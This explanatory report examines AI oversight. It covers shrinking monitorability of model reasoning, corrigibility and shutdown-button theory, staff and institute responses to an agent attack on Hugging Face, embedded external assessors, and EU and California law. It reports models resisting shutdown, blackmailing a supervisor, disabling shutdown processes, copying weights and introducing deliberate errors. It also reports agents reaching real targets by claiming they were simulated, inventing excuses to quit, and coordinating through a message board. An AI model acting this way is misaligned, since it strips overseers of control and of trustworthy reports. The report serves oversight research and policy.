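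*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken as models improve.

By December, the institute had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In general, newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what they write. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these findings come from tests the institute ran before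 models were released. Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the leading models then available. The two findings are compatible because the paper studied older models and only one possible cause of reduced monitorability.

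Another possible cause is the model's design. Fortune (2026) describes a reported change in Astra's architecture, called recurrent depth, that lets a model do part of its reasoning without expressing it in ordinary language. This uses less computing power for each prompt, which gives developers a commercial reason to adopt it, but it also leaves less text for a monitor to read. A company that chose such a design would need to compensate with tighter limits on access or better monitoring of the model's actions and internal activations.

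The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This year's monitoring results may therefore not hold for next year's models, even if the monitors improve. A developer would have to measure monitorability again for each new model, and could respond to a large drop by giving that model less access.

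## Can agents be trained and instructed to stop?

If monitors come to see less of what an agent does, safety will depend more on whether the agent stops when someone tells it to, or when it has no permitted way to continue. The office manager can always end a run by shutting down the harness, but she has to notice a problem first, and an agent halted while merging customer records may leave them in a mess. An agent that stops willingly can finish its current step, report what it has done and wait.

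Years before language models could use tools, theorists were working on how to build an agent that would stop when instructed. Their results help explain why adding a stop command is not enough.

### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to be corrected, redirected or shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out four requirements for it in *Corrigibility*. The system should tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it creates.

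They then studied one small part of this, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. It earns points for its task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed number of points, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Choosing c is difficult. Suppose the task is worth 10 points, the manager will press the button with probability 0.3, and the agent loses 1 point if it interferes with the button.

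| Points for shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get the button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 |

With 2 points for shutting down, the agent does best by blocking the button. With 15, it does best by getting itself shut down, which could be just as dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. When shutting down is worth as much as carrying on, the agent has no reason to interfere. The two values don't have to match exactly in this example, because interfering loses the agent 1 point. Without that penalty, only an exact match would remove the incentive.

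Researchers call this approach utility indifference. Its weakness is that an agent that scores the same whether or not its shutdown button is pressed has no reason to keep the button working. Repairing a broken button would take effort without raising the agent's score. Soares and colleagues knew of no scoring rule that met all their requirements.

They also rejected penalising the agent for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still have a reason to interfere, so it would look for forms of interference the penalty did not cover. They compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

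Language models do not compute an explicit score like this before each action, so the results are better evidence of what a training reward could encourage than of how current agents decide.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent might also learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended to teach it.

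Their solution is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how good an action is by adding the immediate reward r to the value of what comes next, reduced by a discount γ:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

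If the operator forces the robot to stop after it steps outside, Sarsa counts the forced stop against stepping outside. Q-learning ignores the stop and judges stepping outside by the best action the robot could have taken next. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof requires that interruptions are not certain at first, so that the robot can still explore. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward for the task, which is often the harder problem.

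An office agent normally learns nothing lasting when someone stops it, because its weights don't change while it works. The result matters more for training, where an interruption that lowers the score can teach a model to avoid interruptions. But a language model can also learn about shutdown from text, and a better rule for learning from interruptions doesn't affect what it learns that way.

### The off-switch game

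An indifferent agent leaves the button alone but has no reason to keep it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have such a reason. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch the robot off.

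Suppose the office agent wants to merge a batch of customer records. It believes the merge is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.9, because the records are duplicates, and −20 with probability 0.1, because they belong to different people. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

If the agent defers to a manager who always judges correctly, she allows the good merge and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

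0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 as long as e is below 2/11, or about 0.18, so an agent that cared only about the manager's interests would ask her first if she was right more than about 82% of the time. It would keep the off switch because it could learn something from her decision.

The agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the merge is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if the manager's error rate, e, is below about 2%. A manager who errs 5% of the time would get the final say in the first case but not in this one. That may be fine if the agent's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, the agent will bypass her when it most needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one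 will be ineffective.

*The Off-Switch Game* accepts that an agent should not always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. The paper's main model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, whereas the office example uses a fixed error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about beliefs and errors typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

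The game also leaves out the effect of delay. If waiting lost the agent 2 points, it would gain nothing by asking even a manager who never made mistakes. The game has only one decision, and the manager is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable the switch, get the information from that source and then decide for itself.

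The most important assumption is that the robot is trying to serve the person at all. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about a goal is not enough if the goal itself is wrong. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Similarly, an agent that learned in training to please a grader might defer to the grader and ignore the manager.

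### Thornley's shutdown problem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) explains Thornley's theorem about why these requirements conflict. An agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it expects to do better by its own standards with the button unpressed, and it will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do better that way.

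The theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are familiar conditions on consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog wants to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring the request, contrary to the sixth assumption. Thorstad is mainly arguing against using the theorem to predict an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. His objection works only for agents that care enough about what people want, so developers would still have to train agents that do.

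Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by prolonging one. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to extend the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and to choose almost at random between a short game and a long one.

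This training makes agents less effective. If the short game offers one coin and the long game five, an ordinary agent will always extend the game and collect five, while an agent trained this way will average three. Thorstad calls the loss a safety tax, and it has no upper limit because the long game could offer any number of coins. The manager would also suffer this loss if her agent had no preference between stopping after 200 addresses and stopping after 2,000.

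### Do current models resist shutdown?

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad considers a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive so far. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

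Telling the models in the user's prompt to comply with shutdown greatly reduced the rate for two of them, to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only lowered it to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the remaining resistance in three leading models in two different ways. One was to explain that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The other was to tell them that the developers were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. That explanation should have made a model that wanted to survive resist more, so it is more likely that the models had treated the shutdown as an obstacle to their task and that the instructions had not made clear which took priority.

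Thorstad adds that this was one study of one task in which no model could do much harm, and that one model caused most of the trouble. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the study, but they are less reassuring for an office, where a manager who ends a run in a hurry won't explain how to comply or why. Without an instruction about priority, three capable models usually kept working.

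The results in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* are harder to explain as a misunderstood task. All the models in that study, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect themselves or another model. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes and copied model weights elsewhere. Nobody had given them the goal of protecting another model. This behaviour is closer to goal preservation than anything in the maths experiment, though researchers designed these scenarios too. When METR reviewed incidents at four AI companies, it gave little weight to staged demonstrations like these.

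### Commands, not claims

Anthropic now advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". The wording matters when the claim is false, as it was in all four of the company's incidents. If an agent is told it has no internet access and then reaches the internet, it has to decide whether the prompt is wrong or the internet is fake, whereas an instruction not to use the internet applies in both cases.

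The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions. For the address job, the manager might write "Change addresses only for customers in the spreadsheet, and do not email anyone", without claiming that the account can't send email. Anthropic bases this advice on its incidents. The advice would be easy to test by running the same task with each wording and the same open connection.

A prompt may have a large effect. With ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, the tendency of OpenAI's models to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the prompt. A 100-fold drop also doesn't mean the remaining risk was small. If agents had attacked infrastructure in one run in ten before, they would still do so in one run in 1,000, or about ten agents in a test with 10,000.

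Reminders during a run are weaker, since their effect on Mythos 5 faded within a few turns. Questioning a model is weaker still. At various points during a run, Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 cases it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it did.

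Mythos 5 responded similarly when researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted that its actions might do real harm. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back in only 7%. An agent can evidently state the right principle and then decide that its own case is an exception, so a manager should not take a good answer as a sign that the agent will stop.

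### A way out of a broken task

An agent that has been told what not to do may still have a task it can't finish. Anthropic tested giving the agent an acceptable way to quit. It took the record of its internal research model's incident and added to the instructions that the model could end the task with a particular command if it believed a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason, and it would not be penalised.

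When the researchers restarted the run at the point where the model found its target had gone down, the model used the exit within four turns in every replay. When they restarted it later, while the model was working out whether it was on the real internet, the model used the exit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

The later restart gave the model more turns but produced fewer exits. By then the model had moved on from the dead target and was looking for another way to reach the flag, which may have made it harder to turn back. The situation was also less clear, since a suspicious-looking internet is less obviously a fault than a dead target. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either way an exit seems most useful if the agent knows about it from the start.

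In another set of replays, the model had no way to exit the task, and the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the systems around it were real. It never tried to attack them, but in every replay it began looking for other, simulated targets that might count, rather than giving up. Anthropic concluded that a strong drive to finish, combined with no way to abort, left the model prone to mistaking a real target for a simulated one.

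The exit command also has to work. In January, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the harness was faulty and the run continued. A tester could try the exit command before a long job to check that it stops the run.

Models can also abuse the option to quit without penalty. When Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes it flagged involved a made-up excuse to give up. In one, the model called a task infeasible, reconsidered, and then declared it impossible. Asking a model why it quit helps only if someone checks whether the reason is true.

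### Rewarding an agent for stopping

Developers can also train agents to stop at real obstacles. On a training task with no honest solution, an agent that stops usually scores 0, the same as one that tries honestly and fails. The grader could instead give a reward q, between 0 and 1, for stopping. If cheating would succeed with probability s and score 1, stopping has a higher expected reward than cheating when q > s.

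A hard task can look like an impossible one. If an agent has a chance w of solving a hard task honestly, and the grader gives the reward q for stopping there too, the agent does better to stop whenever q > w. The reward therefore has to be above s, the chance that a cheat succeeds, and below w. If cheats succeed 60% of the time and honest attempts at hard tasks succeed 30% of the time, no value of q works, so the grader has to be able to tell which tasks are impossible.

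Anthropic takes an existing training task and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The grader then rewards the agent only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Because Anthropic put the obstacle there, it knows that stopping is right, and it can leave the reward for solvable tasks unchanged.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also developing training environments in which an agent encounters new tools, exposed credentials or persuasive fellow agents and must stay within its original task and permissions.

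Other new environments teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. They respond to the incident in which an agent attacked Hugging Face after another agent posted "GO". Some agents on the same message board refused to take part, so the models could already refuse. This distrust is hard to teach well because agents that work in teams need to follow some of one another's instructions, so they have to learn to check who authorised the agent giving them. OpenAI described this work in August but gave no results.

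OpenAI reported that its long-running model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that it stayed aligned for longer after being trained to remember them. OpenAI gives no figures, but the result suggests that some apparent disobedience is forgetting, which developers can address without changing the model's goals.

### Why Anthropic left some of this training out

Anthropic had early versions of a few of its stopping environments ready when it trained Mythos 5. It was unsure of their quality, had little evidence that they would help, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It therefore trained one version of the model with the environments and another without them. The second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

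The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable. Anthropic expected customers to agree and released it as Mythos 5.

It is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained that copy further with a broader set of alignment environments. It then compared the retrained model with the released one in simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning. An AI grader scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

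| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Same checkpoint trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The mean fell by 2.4 points with the added environments, about twice the 1.1-point improvement from the training that Mythos 5 actually received. This is fairly good evidence that the added environments helped, because both models started from the same checkpoint. But the test measured how the models reasoned, and only in simulations, so it doesn't show that the added training would have prevented the PyPI incident.

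Anthropic no longer believes that the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness. Its original choice is still easy to understand. A model that asks fewer questions is obviously useful from the first day, but stopping at the right moment may not help for months, and even then the only sign is that an incident didn't happen. Anthropic's tests at the time could not detect the difference. It says it won't accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models.

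### Will the lesson carry over?

A developer can train an agent on only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that makes this look like a serious problem. They assume that training determines what an agent values only in the situations it has seen, and that all reward functions consistent with the training are equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and nine equally lasting ways to keep going, the agent would then prefer shutting down at most about one time in ten.

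Thorstad thinks the assumption is implausible for current models, because they learn general ideas from their training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never seen one. Anthropic's comparison gives his view some support, because the added training improved the model's reasoning in scenarios that Anthropic had kept out of training.

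However, the carry-over is uneven. Anthropic replayed recorded incidents from just before key decisions, with newer models taking the next turn. Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay of the Mythos 5 incident, but went ahead in nearly every replay of the incident involving the internal model. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent and declined in about 75% to 85% of replays of each of the three incidents tested.

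Anthropic also built simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may therefore behave better on a real network, but Mythos 5 also stated that its surroundings were simulated when it was on a real network.

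### Microsoft's draft code

Developers also have to decide what a model should do when finishing a task conflicts with staying under human control. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can only finish it by working around the rules.

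If Microsoft means the ranking strictly, no amount of finished work makes up for a loss of control. With the points in the shutdown-button example, by contrast, a valuable enough task could make interference worthwhile. Theorists call such strict preferences non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need them, and adds shutdown instructions to a game in which an agent can defer to a person, block its own shutdown or cause it.

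A strict ranking would sometimes give a bad result. If an outdated rule barred the office agent from the backup folder on the night the main disk failed, the agent would have to obey and let the data be lost. The manager might well accept that loss, because she can correct the rule in the morning and because an agent that makes exceptions for good reasons may also make them for bad ones.

Training agents to follow the ranking will be harder than writing it. Reinforcement learning relies on numerical scores, and a grader can lower an agent's score for breaking a rule only if it detects the violation. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the document was published. It plans to use a revised version to guide its development from 2027.

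## Who decides when to stop an agent, and who checks?

A rule that agents must accept shutdown helps only if someone decides to shut one down. Suppose the office agent starts emailing customers about their merged records while the manager is at lunch. A trainee sees the emails going out but doesn't know whether she asked for them or whether he is allowed to stop the agent. By the time he reaches her, 400 customers have received one. Human oversight requires someone who has the time, information and authority to stop an agent all at once. Here the trainee had only the time, and the manager found out too late to use her authority.

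### Too many requests

The manager could have the agent ask before every action, but each request takes some of her attention. Suppose she can properly examine ten requests a day and clicks "allow" on the rest without reading them. If one of the day's n requests is harmful and is equally likely to be any of them, her chance of examining it is 10/n. With ten requests she is certain to examine it, but with 200 her chance is 5%.

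Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's article on how it built the tool's auto mode. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but someone who has just approved 50 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

Experienced users are less likely to approve each of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening, which works only while they are watching.

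A more direct measurement comes from Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), who studied software that reminds doctors about recommended care in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the doctor 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, four extra reminders would reduce the likelihood to about a quarter of what it was (0.7⁴). Supervising an agent is a different job, but it puts a similar demand on attention.

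### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

Approval requests played no part in the Hugging Face attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the several chances its staff had to stop the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No wider response |
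| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An outage on the package server, then signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline, replaced it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity involving the server's accounts | Staff stopped the active tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

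The first sighting came about six weeks before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and the June alert came two weeks before. On June 27, the responders had time to act and knew that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route through the network. They may have let the run continue because agents normally scan networks in a hacking test.

OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the June responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders treated the outage as a security flaw in the server. Staff fixed the flaw, but the tests resumed before anyone had worked out why the agents had been exploiting it.

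Ending the June run might not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs on the rebuilt server. To prevent it, staff would probably have had to keep similar tests on hold until they understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

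Stopping the model completely also took ten days after the July 19 alert. To stop a model, someone has to know everywhere it is running. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work on the internal model's family, but they then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

### An hour at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted much faster once it had an alert. According to AISI, the team running the hacking test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on the morning of July 28, and soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. Within about an hour, the institute had declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

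Staff ended the runs before they knew how bad the problem was, then spent the following days working out what the agents had done. The people who understood the test also joined the response at once, whereas OpenAI's knowledge of the message board stayed with separate teams.

The institute had an easier decision, though. It had 122 runs to deal with, whereas about 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board in July. An attack on a real project is also harder to dismiss than scanning inside a test network, and OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier had shown what such an alert might mean. The hour is counted from the alert, and by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for three days, so a quick decision could not make up for late detection.

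### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most severe alerts, such as one for a breach of a critical security boundary, now page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiments involved. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The company also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of a detection, so a severe case should lead to a pause within about an hour if someone responds.

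This rule makes stopping a run the default, so responders now need a reason to let it continue rather than a reason to stop it. However, the limit applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on how OpenAI rates them. The June 27 responders knew the activity was real and judged that it could continue.

OpenAI is therefore drawing up severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond. Possible triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which were happening in June. The new procedure will also settle who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The restart in July showed that the power to approve a restart matters as much as the power to stop a run.

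In August, OpenAI set out plans to rely less on people over time. It is building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page within a short time, and tools to halt every run of a given type across the company. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI did not report at the time how the 30-minute rule had worked on a real alert.

### Automatic or human stopping?

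An automatic stop is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes by interrupting useful work. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the harm that a pause would prevent, and C the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing at once is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

In the earlier example of a company monitoring 10 million sessions, only one first-stage alert in 112 was real. If a needless pause costs $500, stopping automatically on these alerts pays off only if each stop on a real alert prevents more than about $55,000 of harm on average. After the second stage, 81 of 181 alerts were real, so the threshold falls to about $600. A company could therefore let accurate alarms stop almost any run but reserve less accurate ones for runs that could do serious damage.

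Automatic stops have weaknesses besides the risk of leaving work half done. The software responds only to behaviour its designers anticipated, whereas the maintainer in the UK test refused the malicious code without an alarm to prompt them. An agent might also interfere with the stopping system. Axios reports that the secrets OpenAI's agents read on July 19 included sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

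Relying on people alone to stop an agent is slow, and they may find reasons not to stop it. Staff may be asleep, misunderstand an alert or want a long experiment to finish. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, a period that could easily include a night.

For most work, the best arrangement is probably an automatic pause, like the one OpenAI built for its long-running model, after which a person decides whether to resume. The agent then pauses even when no one is available to stop it. The manager could have the harness pause her agent if it tried to email more than ten customers, and decide later whether to allow it.

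### Outside assessors

The people who decide whether to stop an agent usually work for the company that would lose out by stopping it. Outsiders can check their decisions only if the company gives them access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack but limited them to events from July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The decisions in May, in June and on July 5 came earlier, so the public account of them rests on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose.

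Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model from outside could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, wants assessors placed inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

Anthropic has gone further towards this than OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees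 to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September. The pilot that followed in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses how models work internally. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, describes a six-week project and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

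| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring data | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data | Confidential information, and some of what employees say | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

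All three assessors can say publicly how redactions affected their work. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

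The restriction on Transluce matters most for incidents like the one in July, in which an internal-only model did most of the damage. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings.

METR's role in the pilot is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

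Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with anyone OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

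The objection about internal messages is strong, given what went wrong before the July attack. The June responders knew about the message board, but the leaders did not. An assessor could easily have missed that gap by reading only test results and formal documents, but might have found it by reading staff discussions.

Even when an outside reviewer has broad access, the public does not get to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know roughly what the redacted evidence concerned, but otherwise have to trust METR.

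METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreement can put pressure on a company to act, but these arrangements cover access and publication, and the company decides whether to stop a run.

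### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people qualify for credit. An agent that corrects addresses would not normally count as high-risk.

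Under the original text of the EU AI Act, most duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An office that uses an agent to screen applicants should plan as though the duties already apply unless it has confirmed that a delay covers its system.

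The Act can cover agents that a company uses only internally, because it treats a company's own use as putting a system into service. An in-house hiring agent would therefore fall under the rules even if no customer used it. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system is on the market or in service, so it probably doesn't cover hacking tests on unreleased models.

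The Act's incident-reporting duties have similar gaps. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but this duty applies to models on the European market. It would therefore be easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, than to the internal model that led the attack. An incident must also meet the legal definition of serious, which covers outcomes such as death, major property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure.

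California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's systems and nobody was injured, the developer might therefore not have to report it.

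Investigators can also use their general powers, but only after an incident. These powers apply whether or not the model was on sale. In August, Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

Congress has three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none was law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how clearly they would reach agents that never leave the company:

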